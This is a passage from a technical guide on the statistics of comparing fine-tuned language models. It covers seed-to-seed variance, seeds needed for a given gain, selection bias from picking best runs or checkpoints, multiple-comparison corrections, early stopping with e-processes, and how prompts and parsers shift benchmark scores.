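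An error bar computed from one model's answers is based on how its results vary between questions. The run term is the same for every question, so the error bar doesn't include it. Suppose the baseline's only run in the invented example scored 1.5 points below its recipe's average. A paired comparison would correctly include those 1.5 points in the gap between the two models, but they don't reflect a difference between the two methods.

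The standard deviation across seeds leaves out the noise from the choice of questions, because every run is tested on the same 1,319 GSM8K problems. If a paper reports 72.0 ± 0.3 over three seeds, the 0.3 describes how much the score varies with retraining. The uncertainty about accuracy on new problems of the same kind is larger, about 1.2 points for a single model at 72%.

Comparing single runs produces both false positives and false negatives. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2021 simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues, in which comparisons with one run per method found a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three in four real ones.

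### What researchers have measured

The largest spread in recent work comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They used LoRA and tens of thousands of worked solutions to teach a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Over several weeks they compared training sets and schedules, and interpreted the differences. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and tested each model on the same 1,000 Greek questions at temperature zero, so neither the questions nor the decoding could add noise.

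| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation is 4.4 points and the range is 7.7, more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured by comparing single runs. They withdrew or corrected five conclusions. The size of this variation does not apply directly to the four English benchmarks, because the scores come from different test questions, though these include Greek translations of GSM8K and WinoGrande.

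Islam measured much smaller effects, but a single seed was still misleading. On Llama-3.2-1B, AQLoRA led QLoRA by 1.1 points in the first run of each. Over three seeds, the lead shrank to 0.3 points (72.2 against 71.9), because QLoRA's first run was its worst. On phi-1.5, the two methods were effectively tied over six seeds each (74.78 against 74.69).

Zhang and colleagues also trained two Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, three times for each method, using only 200 text sequences per run. The standard deviations were 0.13 to 0.35 points on MMLU and 0.21 to 0.48 on GSM8K. Even so, averaging three runs reversed one result. On GSM8K with the smaller model, their method beat LoRA on ordinary text by 94.16 to 93.93 in the single-run comparison, a gap of three problems, but lost by 93.78 to 93.93 in the three-run averages.

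At least seven of the paper's three-run baseline averages on MMLU and GSM8K equal the earlier single-run scores to the second decimal. Averages of three varying runs would rarely match one run that closely, let alone seven times. The paper does not explain the matches, so the baselines' reported spread is weaker evidence of training noise than it would otherwise be.

Alderete and colleagues ran the study with the most seeds. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, on 400-million-weight models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They used 15 seeds for most combinations of model and method, and nine for the two that needed the most compute.

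| Work | Models | Test | Runs per method | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 and 14 billion weights | MMLU | 3 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 and 14 billion weights | GSM8K | 3 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Islam | 1.4 billion weights | Average of eight tests | 6 | 0.22–0.37 |
| Alderete and colleagues, full fine-tuning | 400 million weights | Prompt safety | 9–15 | 0.4–1.5 |
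| Alderete and colleagues, LoRA | 400 million weights | Prompt safety | 9–15 | 0.7–2.0 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 36 billion weights | 1,000 Greek questions | 3 | 4.4 |

### Why the spread differs so much

Part of the answer is how many questions the training affects. Suppose two runs of one recipe disagree on D of N questions, and each disagreement falls either way like a fair coin. The gap between the runs then has a standard deviation of √D/N. That is √2 times the standard deviation of a single run, so

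standard deviation of one run = √(D/2) / N

A standard deviation of 0.21 points on GSM8K means that two runs disagree on about 15 problems (D), or roughly 1% of the test. Zhang and colleagues' light training probably changed few answers, and at 94% accuracy few were in doubt. By the same formula, a larger test tends to have a smaller spread. If two runs disagree on 10% of the questions, the standard deviation is about 0.6 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on MMLU.

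Independent chance differences on each question cannot explain the spread in the Greek result. A standard deviation of 4.4 points would require two runs to disagree on about 3,900 questions, but the test has only 1,000, so the three models must differ in some systematic way. Kirouane and Petrocheilos traced the swings mainly to logic questions, whose answers are true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed cut accuracy on questions whose answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had drifted towards answering "unknown". The logic score is the average over the three kinds of answer, and the overall score is the average of logic, maths and commonsense. If all the parts count equally, a fall of 67 points for one kind of answer lowers the logic score by about 22 points and the overall score by about 7.5, which is the gap between the first two runs.

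Answer format varied with accuracy across the three seeds. The prompt asked for a final line in a fixed form, and the scorer searched the rest of the reply only if that line was missing. The least accurate run omitted the line in 41% of its answers, and the other two omitted it in 10% and 3%. GSM8K scores also depend on a parser, so a seed that changes how a model ends its answers can change the score without changing the model's arithmetic. The three models were similar on other measurements. All of them reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long.

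The learning rate also affects how much scores vary between seeds. Alderete and colleagues first trained with conventional learning rates fixed in advance. Over 15 seeds, LoRA scored 82.6 (standard deviation 1.99) and full fine-tuning scored 84.6 (standard deviation 0.39). They then searched for the best rate for each method and repeated the comparison. LoRA's best rate was a quarter of the original, and its standard deviation fell to 0.65. A rate that is too high makes some runs go badly, and three of LoRA's original 15 runs, which scored 77.7 to 80.7, had produced most of its spread. A standard deviation therefore applies to the particular settings used, and another paper's figure for LoRA may be wrong by a factor of three for a different setup.

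Published figures for training noise look small for two more reasons. Averages over several tests, such as Islam's, usually vary less than a score on WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone. Some seed experiments also leave out part of the random variation. For his GSM8K comparison, Islam trained on 20,000 problems from a larger collection. New seeds that only reshuffle those problems would not show how much a different 20,000 would have changed the score.

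### How many seeds a gain needs

Suppose each method has n runs and both have the same standard deviation σ between runs. The average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n, so the gap between two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). As with the number of questions, 80% power at the 5% level requires a true gap Δ of 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of seeds per method:

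n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

Only the ratio of noise to gain matters, and it is squared.

| True gain | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 16 | 63 | 392 |
| 2 points | 1 | 4 | 16 | 98 |
| 3 points | 1 | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| 5 points | 1 | 1 | 3 | 16 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too low because the formula treats σ as known. Researchers who have to estimate σ from the same few runs need closer to six seeds than four to detect a 2-point gain with σ = 1. A result of 1 means that training noise is small compared with the gain, but a single run is not enough to establish that.

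Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, uses this formula to argue that most published small gains are indefensible. Verma's runs trained a model on rewards for its own answers, such as a point for each correct one, and their scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation, the formula requires 16 seeds to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Verma remarks that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

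The arithmetic is right, but the figure of a hundred seeds assumes a standard deviation of 5 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the same gain needs about four seeds, and with the 0.2 to 0.5 points of the lightly trained models above, training noise is barely an obstacle. In Verma's own runs, the standard deviation when training with 4-bit weights was about a third of that with 16-bit weights, which cut the seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. His rule is a good way to check a claim, provided that the standard deviation comes from the recipe in question. He also warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the error from a small test set, in place of the standard deviation between seeds.

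The formula can be applied to gains reported as single numbers. With a small Gemma model that writes out its reasoning, Sick and colleagues report gains of 8.2 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MMLU. If σ were 2, the GSM8K gain would need one seed per method and the MMLU gain 44. If σ were 5, they would need six and 272. The GSM8K gain is large enough to stand out from most plausible training noise. The MMLU gain is credible only if σ is well under a point, which is possible on a test that large but needs to be measured.

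### What three seeds can show

Researchers who repeat their runs often use three per method. Three runs are usually enough to expose a lead that rested on one lucky run, but they give a poor estimate of the spread, because a standard deviation from three numbers is itself very noisy. If the scores are normally distributed, the chi-squared distribution gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the estimate.

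| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 0.73 | 1.6 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos state that the standard deviation in the Greek experiment, estimated at 4.4, could therefore be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting a 2-point gain would take 21 seeds per method if the true value is 2.3 and about 3,000 if it is 27.7. For a stricter 90% power, they calculated that they needed about 11 seeds to detect their largest single-run effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, more than they could run in either case.

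The spread estimated from three runs can also be far too small. Islam compared the variance of a new method, AQLoRA, with that of QLoRA on phi-1.5. With three seeds each, AQLoRA's variance was 71 times QLoRA's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03) that made AQLoRA look erratic. The ratio fell to 1.9 with four seeds each and 1.2 with six. QLoRA's first three scores, 74.74, 74.71 and 74.80, were unusually close together. The fourth was 74.30, which raised QLoRA's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.23.

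With a different scaling of the LoRA update, AQLoRA's accuracy was 0.29 points above its baseline's over three seeds, with p = 0.005 and no overlap between the two sets of runs. Over six seeds the lead was 0.32 points, but p rose to 0.14 because the estimated standard deviations had grown from about 0.06 to about 0.35.

A permutation test makes no assumption about the spread of scores, but with three seeds per method it can never give a p-value below 0.10. If the two methods are equally good, all 20 ways of dividing the six runs into two groups of three are equally likely. In two of them, the three best runs all belong to the same method, so complete separation happens by luck one time in ten. With four seeds per method, the lowest possible p-value is 0.03.

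A standard deviation describes occasional failed runs badly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos read their three scores as two normal runs and one failure, and suggest that about one run in three may land some 8 points low. If that is right and both methods fail equally often, only the baseline would fail in 2/9 (22%) of comparisons with one run each, giving the new method an unearned 8-point lead. Three runs of one method would include no failure 30% of the time, or 73% of the time if the failure rate were one in ten. When a recipe sometimes breaks, publishing every run's score is more useful than publishing a mean with an error bar, because readers can then see whether the method raises the usual score or only fails less often.

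### One interval for both kinds of noise

Training several seeds per method makes it possible to put both kinds of noise into one standard error. For every question, take the share of the new method's n runs that answered it correctly and subtract the same share for the baseline. The average of these differences is the gain. Their standard deviation divided by √N is Q, the standard error due to the questions. Then

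SE² = (s_A² + s_B²)/n + Q²

where s_A and s_B are the two methods' standard deviations across seeds. This counts the remainder from the earlier formula twice, because the luck of one model on one question affects both the spread between runs and the spread between questions. The interval is slightly too wide as a result, which is the safer error.

For example, suppose the invented paper reported results from five seeds per method and the average gain on GSM8K was still 2.0 points. Suppose also that Q is 0.6, which is lower than the 1.26 Wang's rule gives for a single pair of models because averaging over runs removes part of that. The interval then depends on how much the runs vary.

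| Standard deviation across seeds | Training part of the SE | Question part | Combined SE | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.6 | 1.40 | −0.7 to 4.7 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 0.6 | 3.22 | −4.3 to 8.3 |

These intervals use the usual multiplier of 1.96. Where training noise dominates, a multiplier closer to 2.3 is more appropriate with five seeds per method, and it would widen the intervals in the last two rows further.

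In the first row, almost all the uncertainty comes from the questions. Training 50 more seeds would leave the interval at about 0.8 to 3.2, and only more problems of the same kind would narrow it. In the last row, the questions add little uncertainty, so extra computing is best used for more runs. A paper that reports only one of these two sources can misstate its uncertainty by a factor of three or more, and a reader cannot tell in which direction.

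The sources of noise to include in a confidence interval depend on the claim. A developer deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint can leave out noise from training, because nobody is going to retrain it. The interval for a claim about benchmark accuracy alone can leave out noise from the choice of questions. The interval for a claim that a fine-tuning method improves mathematical reasoning should include both.

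### Cheaper designs

Each seed requires a whole training run, so researchers look for ways to use fewer. One way is to run both methods on the same seeds and compare them seed by seed, as in a paired comparison of questions. In Alderete and colleagues' experiment, two methods with the same seed saw the training examples in the same order and started any new weights of the same shape from the same values. Pairing seeds takes no extra compute, but it narrows the interval only if the two methods tend to do well on the same seeds.

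Pairing by question works because a hard problem is hard for both models. There is no similar reason for a seed that helps one method to help another, particularly when rounding alone causes as much variation as the seed. Pairing by seed can even widen the interval. Islam published the score of every run, so anyone can compute the interval both ways.

| Comparison over six shared seeds | Gain | 95% margin, runs treated as independent | 95% margin, runs paired by seed |
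|---|---|---|---|
| AQLoRA against QLoRA | 0.09 | ±0.30 | ±0.36 |
| The same methods with the other scaling | 0.32 | ±0.44 | ±0.56 |

In both comparisons the two methods' scores had a slightly negative correlation across seeds, so subtracting them seed by seed added noise. Pairing also means estimating the spread from six differences instead of twelve scores, which requires a larger multiplier for the interval. Alderete and colleagues used the same seeds for both methods but computed intervals that treat the runs as independent, a sensible default unless earlier runs have shown a clear correlation. Researchers should choose between the two calculations before seeing the results, because picking the narrower interval afterwards understates the uncertainty.

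For a fixed total number of runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods is smallest when each method's number of runs is proportional to its standard deviation. In the first comparison by Alderete and colleagues, LoRA's standard deviation was five times that of full fine-tuning, so 25 LoRA runs and 5 full fine-tuning runs would have given a standard error of 0.43 points, compared with 0.52 for 15 of each. Choosing this split requires rough estimates of both standard deviations from pilot runs.

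Reducing σ is the most effective way to reduce the number of runs, because the number of seeds needed depends on its square. When the better learning rate cut LoRA's standard deviation from 1.99 to 0.65, it cut the LoRA runs needed for a given precision about ninefold. But results from a less noisy recipe apply only to that recipe. Verma had claimed from one seed that training with 4-bit weights was as good as with 16-bit weights. He later retracted that claim but kept the separate finding that the 4-bit runs varied less.

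In the first comparison of the 15-seed study, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.06 points, with a 90% interval of 1.17 to 2.95. The lead was therefore real for those settings, but 15 seeds were not enough to tell whether it was larger or smaller than the preset 2-point equivalence margin. After a learning-rate search, LoRA led by 0.37 points across another 15 seeds per method, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.75, well inside the margin. The first comparison had measured the gap accurately, but most of that gap came from the learning rate.

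Runs that a team has already trained for other purposes can also serve as repeats. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 15 models from their project's history. Six had trained only on worked solutions and averaged 73.6, while nine had also trained in a second phase on ordinary conversations and averaged 66.7. Only about four of the 5,005 ways of dividing 15 models into groups of six and nine give so large a gap (p = 0.0008), so the difference is clear despite a standard deviation of 4.4. However, the models had also trained on different versions of the data, which were not balanced between the groups. When they compared only models that shared a version, just 16 divisions were possible, and the real one ranked second (p = 0.125).

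## Choosing what to report and reporting too early

If a team trains a new method with five seeds and compares the highest score with a single baseline run, it will usually report a gain even when the method does nothing. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Suppose n runs are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The expected highest score is then the mean plus κ × σ, where κ depends only on n.

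| Runs | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the best of five runs should score about 2.3 points above the recipe's average, which is more than the gain in the invented GSM8K example. Reporting the average of the five runs removes the bias from picking the best one.

If a team picks the best seed on one set of questions and scores it on another, the new score is an unbiased estimate of that checkpoint's accuracy, which is all a developer needs before releasing it. But the checkpoint may really be better than those the method usually produces, so its score can still overstate the method's typical accuracy.

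Learning rates and other settings are different, because a better setting is a real part of the method. Here only some of the winner's lead is luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the split. If the settings' true accuracies have standard deviation s and each score has noise with standard deviation e, the winner's expected lead over the average setting is

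κ × √(s² + e²)

and a share e²/(s² + e²) of that lead is luck. With eight settings and s = e = 1 point, the winner leads by 2 points, of which 1 is real.

Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates scores in loops where a Qwen model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better. They tested GSM8K and two text-classification tasks. When the loops chose on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The loops changed prompts, not weights, but a fine-tuning team that keeps whichever version scores better is selecting in the same way. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

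### One WinoGrande split for tuning and reporting

WinoGrande is especially prone to this problem because researchers often use its 1,267 public development questions for both tuning and reporting. Suppose a useless method has ten settings, all with a true accuracy of 80.0, and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the ten should score about 81.5, the same as the new method in the invented table. With a standard deviation of half a point, the best should score about 80.8.

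The team can avoid this by setting aside some of WinoGrande's training questions, making its choices on those, and evaluating on the development questions once, at the end. It could instead split the 1,267 development questions in half, but the standard error would rise from 1.1 to 1.6 points, and by Wang's rule a gain would have to exceed 3.1 points to be significant.

*NLPG* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own instructions, is a clean example of this design. It used 300 validation questions to choose, froze the choice, and made a single pass over 300 test questions. The set used for choosing can sometimes be small. In *CHART* (2026), researchers trained a search agent with 33 software set-ups and used 50 questions to decide when it had mastered each one. A larger test of 150 questions led to the same decision for 32 of the 33. On the remaining set-up, the agent scored 90% on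 the small test and 78% on the larger one, so the researchers took all their reported numbers from the larger test.

A team with no unused test questions left can still estimate how much choosing the best-scoring model inflated its result. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) draw random samples of a benchmark's questions, rank all the models again on each sample, and measure how far each sample's winner exceeds its own score on the full benchmark. The average excess, scaled to account for the smaller samples, estimates the inflation in the top score on the full benchmark. Estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. To check the correction, they ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on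 the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The same calculation would work for ten settings of one method if the team had kept the per-question results. It corrects only for luck with the questions, so a setting that had a lucky training run would still look good.

### Checkpoints chosen by their test scores

Whether a paper shows a gain can depend on which checkpoint it reports. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents select training data for five rounds of LoRA fine-tuning and reported the same runs in three ways. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Code working on a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, averaged over five subjects and three seeds.

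| Model reported | Change from the untuned model, in points |
|---|---|
| The last round | −0.7 |
| The round that did best on separate questions | +1.7 |
| The best round for each subject, by the reported test itself | +2.8 |

The middle row is a fair result for anyone who would keep a validation set in practice. The last row does not describe an actual model, because it can combine the maths score from one round with the medicine score from another.

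Some careful studies also select results using the test set. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with about 20 of its variants. For GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, they trained each model with one seed for ten epochs (passes through the training data), tested it after every epoch, and reported the best of the ten test results.

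Reporting the best epoch for every method treats them all alike, which is a partial defence. But the bonus from picking the best epoch is κ × σ, so it is larger for a method whose scores vary more between epochs. If the ten scores were independent, a standard deviation of 0.5 points would add 0.8 points and one of 1.5 would add 2.3. The true bonuses are smaller because each epoch continues from the one before, so the scores are not independent.

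Only one variant, RaSA, clearly beat LoRA's best average on GLUE, by 81.37 to 79.66. Each figure is the highest test score from seven learning rates. More than half of the 1.71-point lead comes from a six-question difference on WNLI, where RaSA got 40 of 71 questions right and LoRA got 34. Several models that had plainly failed to train, scoring near chance on the other tasks, also got exactly 40 right, apparently by giving every question the same answer.

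Verma describes choosing a checkpoint on far too few questions. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool and compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions, but 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions from each. The standard error with 36 questions is about 8 points, so chance and picking the highest scorer can easily account for the drops of 11.1 and 6.7 points.

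They may not account for all of it. A later evaluation of the same model, also with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 23.1% across datasets, compared with 30.8% in the earlier one. Verma has not established why, but lists different question files, answer extraction and search set-up among the possible causes. He considers the checkpoint's first place settled, because it held in both evaluations, but its absolute score unresolved. His rule is to use 36 questions only as a rough check, since the 95% margin is about 16 points either way, and at least 500 to choose a checkpoint, which reduces the margin to 4.4 points. Using more questions also reduces the winner's bonus, but removing it requires fresh questions.

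### Several benchmarks at once

Authors can also choose which benchmarks to report. If a method does nothing and the results on eight benchmarks are independent, it will still beat the baseline on at least four of them 64% of the time. A table with only four of those wins would show a gain on every benchmark.

Printing everything leaves a milder problem. A test at the 5% level finds a false difference one time in twenty, so with four independent tests the chance of at least one false difference is

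1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

Half of those differences favour the new method, so the chance of at least one false win is about 10%. The four tests in the invented example are not independent, so the exact figure depends on how strongly their results are related.

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests are related. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of four p-values must be below 0.0125. Holm's correction is never stricter and often leaves more gains significant. It compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. Here is Holm's correction applied to the invented gains, with p-values from Wang's rule.

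| Benchmark | Gain | p | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.0 | 0.013 | 0.0125 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| GSM8K | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| WinoGrande | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

MMLU, the only significant gain before the correction, now narrowly misses the threshold, so Holm's procedure stops and none of the four gains is significant. The evidence for MMLU is the same as before, but the correction accounts for its being the best of four attempts. *When Does Query Expansion Help Agent Memory?* (2026), a paper on how agents retrieve their notes, reports a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.092 for its comparison with the simplest method and says that a confirmatory study should name its main comparison in advance.

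A primary benchmark named before anyone sees results can be tested at the full 5% level. If MMLU had been named, its p-value of 0.013 would count as significant. If GSM8K had been named, the primary result would be p = 0.11, and the MMLU gain would be a secondary finding to test again. The choice has to be on record with a date, because any benchmark can look like the natural choice once the results are in. Naming one benchmark also reduces the number of questions needed. At 80% power, correcting for four tests requires about 1.4 times as many questions to detect the same gap, and Kotawala puts the factor for 40 comparisons at 2.1.

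Results need a correction for multiple comparisons if a gain on any one of four benchmarks would count as success, but not if the claim is that the method improves all four. A claim about all four requires every test to succeed, so adding tests makes a false claim less likely.

### Benchmarks that are still running

Researchers sometimes write up results while some evaluations are unfinished. A partial score is a fair estimate of the final score only if the finished questions are a random sample of the full set, and often they are not. For example, a script that runs MMLU's subjects in alphabetical order starts with abstract algebra and anatomy, so its early score reflects those subjects.

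A GSM8K score read before the run finishes tends to be too high. Evaluation software usually sends many problems to the model at once, and the short answers, which mostly belong to easy problems, come back first. Suppose a model solves 80% of the half that finish first and 60% of the rest. Its score halfway through is 80, and its final score is 70. Comparing two models partway through doesn't cancel the error, because the model that writes shorter answers will have finished more problems, and a different selection of them.

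Shuffling the questions beforehand prevents bias from their order, and waiting for every answer in a batch before scoring it prevents bias from differences in answer speed. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) compared pairs of older language models on ten groups of questions from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, using the first 161 questions in each group. Its guarantee against false findings across the ten groups holds because the questions were revealed in uniformly random order.

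Stopping an evaluation when the result looks good is unsafe even if the questions are in random order. The gap between two equally good models fluctuates as answers arrive, and each look is another chance to catch it at a high point. With a test at the 5% level, the false positive rate rises to about 14% with five equally spaced looks and 19% with ten. Five independent tests would give 23%, but the rate for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from the previous ones.

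Simulations give similar or worse figures. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a 16.5% chance of at least one false alarm when applying an ordinary test to a fair coin after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) monitored simulated models over 2,000 questions, with Holm's correction for the many pairwise comparisons. The rankings contained an error at some point in 30% of runs with McNemar's test and 51% with a paired z-test.

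The simplest protection is to fix the sample size, which for these benchmarks is the whole split, and run the significance test once, at the end. Looking at scores along the way is harmless if the team will finish the run regardless. To be able to stop early, the team can plan its looks and use a stricter threshold. With five equally spaced looks, requiring |z| above 2.41 instead of 1.96 at each look keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

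### Tests that allow stopping at any time

If a team checks its results at unplanned times, it needs a test that stays valid whenever it stops, such as an e-process. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-process as the winnings of someone betting against the hypothesis of no difference.

For two models, the bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fraction λ of it each time the models disagree, always on the new method. A win multiplies the money by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ:

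E = (1 + λ)^won × (1 − λ)^lost

If the models are equally good, each bet is fair and the expected amount of money, E, stays at 1. The chance that the actual amount ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. The team can check after every question and declare a gain as soon as the amount reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

The drawback is a stricter standard. This table gives the highest E that any fixed stake could have reached in the invented example. That makes the method look better than it would in practice, because nobody knows the best stake beforehand.

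| Benchmark | Won | Lost | Ordinary p | Highest possible E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, models that agree more | 96 | 70 | 0.04 | 7.7 |
| GSM8K, models that agree less | 146 | 120 | 0.11 | 3.6 |
| MMLU, disagreements by Wang's rule | 1,665 | 1,525 | 0.013 | 21.6 |

Only MMLU reaches 20, with a stake of 4.4%. A stake of 2% would have ended at 8.7, and a stake of 10% would have lost most of the money. Practical methods adjust the stake as they go, using only past results.

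Sources disagree on how much is lost by using an any-time method. *Rank Confidence Sequences* applies one to real results from 395 models and finds that it loses little when the results are checked at a point planned in advance. Kotawala finds the any-time method stricter than a single test on the same data. On MMLU-Pro, it left five of nine neighbouring pairs of models unresolved, while his fixed-size test left four. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) describes a practical drawback: the stopping point depends on the results, so a repeated evaluation may stop somewhere else.

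*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to put a confidence interval around one model's accuracy. For each possible accuracy, it runs a separate bet that the value is wrong, and the interval contains every value whose bet has not yet reached the threshold. To reduce the number of questions that need scoring, it uses a smaller model's answers to help predict the results on unscored questions. It samples more often from questions where the prediction is likely to be inaccurate, then corrects for the uneven selection using the probability with which it picked each question.

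In the CELEUS paper's simulations, CELEUS intervals missed the true accuracy 2.1% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier method Cer-Eval. Both methods aimed for a 5% miss rate. On a pool of 115,700 MMLU questions, CELEUS needed a median of 3,242 to produce an interval 5 points wide, while a standard e-process needed 8,144. The CELEUS point estimate can be biased when the stopping point depends on the data, so the interval is the result to report.

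CELEUS is less useful for small gains on small benchmarks. To cover accuracy on all similar questions, it widens its interval to allow for the limited size of the question pool. With the paper's settings, this allowance is 0.4 points either way for a pool of 115,700 questions but 4.1 points for GSM8K's 1,319. A GSM8K interval would therefore be at least 8 points wide even after the model had answered every problem, too wide to show a gain of 2 points.

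### When the money runs out

Suppose a team is comparing two models on GSM8K and its computing budget runs out after both have answered 800 of the 1,319 problems. The new model solved 98 problems that the other missed and missed 70 that the other solved, so it leads by 3.5 points, with z = 2.2 and p = 0.03. Reporting the p-value unadjusted may seem reasonable, since the team didn't stop because the result looked good.

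That is reasonable if the problems ran in random order and nobody had seen the scores. The budget does depend slightly on the answers, since long ones cost more, but with 800 shuffled problems this hardly moves the stopping point. If the team was watching the scores, the p-value is much less reliable, because a team that sees a 3.5-point lead may be less likely to look for money to continue than one that sees a deficit. An e-process stays valid even then. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a paper on testing whether models can read price charts, lists "the budget ran out" among the stopping rules its test allows. But even the best stake would give only E = 10.4 here, about half of what is needed. The same 98 wins and 70 losses therefore count as significant only if the team could not see the scores as they came in.

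If more money arrives, the team should run the other 519 problems and report the ordinary test on all 1,319, as originally planned. If those problems show no net gain, the final gain will be 2.1 points. Until then, the team can report the current result with a label such as "Preliminary: +3.5 points on 800 of 1,319 problems, random order, stopped by budget, interim scores visible." It should later print the final score beside the preliminary one. Verma similarly marks claims he has withdrawn as retracted instead of quietly editing them.

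If an evaluation runs through MMLU subject by subject and stops after 25 of the 57, no statistical test can make its score a result for the full benchmark. The team can still report the score as a result for those 25 subjects.

Stopping a training run early is a harder problem, because shuffling the questions can't make up for missing training steps. Verma compared four ways of stabilising the training of one model. A combined method he calls COMBO had the best validation accuracy at step 40 of a planned 100, but he had no later validation scores for it. Ranked by highest training reward over the full budget, it came fourth. Training reward is a weaker measure than validation accuracy, so this doesn't show that COMBO would have lost, but his data support only the claim that it led at step 40.

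## Measuring both models under the same conditions

Two models' scores are comparable only if the measurements differ in nothing but the models' weights. Error bars don't show whether this is true. Suppose two models solve equally many GSM8K problems, but the parser rejects 26 of the baseline's correct answers because of their format. The new method then leads by 2 points, and the lead will probably survive new seeds and a paired test, because the parser makes the same mistake every time.

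Both models have to run on the same questions and benchmark version, with the same prompt, number of worked examples, chat template, answer parser, token limit, decoding settings, software and hardware.

### How each condition moves a score

Benchmarks with nearly the same name can contain different questions. Alibaba reports that its open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 55.4% of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.3% for the same model on MATH-500, a sample of 500 of those problems. The prompts also differed, so the questions may not explain the whole gap. But a paper that fine-tuned this model and compared its own MATH-500 score with the 55.4% would credit fine-tuning with about 9 points that the model already had. Versions of one benchmark can differ too, because maintainers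 correct answer keys and remove duplicates.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised the model's score by 15.0 points. With a prompt made of lorem ipsum placeholder text, the model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than with Qwen's default prompt.

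Worked examples placed before the question show a model how to reason and how to write its final answer. A prompt without any is called zero-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot. Examples matter most for a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions and just continues the text. After a zero-shot question, it may ramble or give the correct answer in a form the parser can't read.

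A chat template wraps the question in markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, and it may add an instruction the evaluator didn't write. Instruction-tuned models are trained with the template, but base models may not be. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official template lowers the scores of Qwen base models.

The size of a measured gain can depend on the parser. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers. Both models answered the same 500 ARC-Challenge questions once, and Lyu scored the stored answers with several parsers.

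| Where the parser looks for the answer | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|
| Only in a box (a formatting command that frames the answer) | 30.6 |
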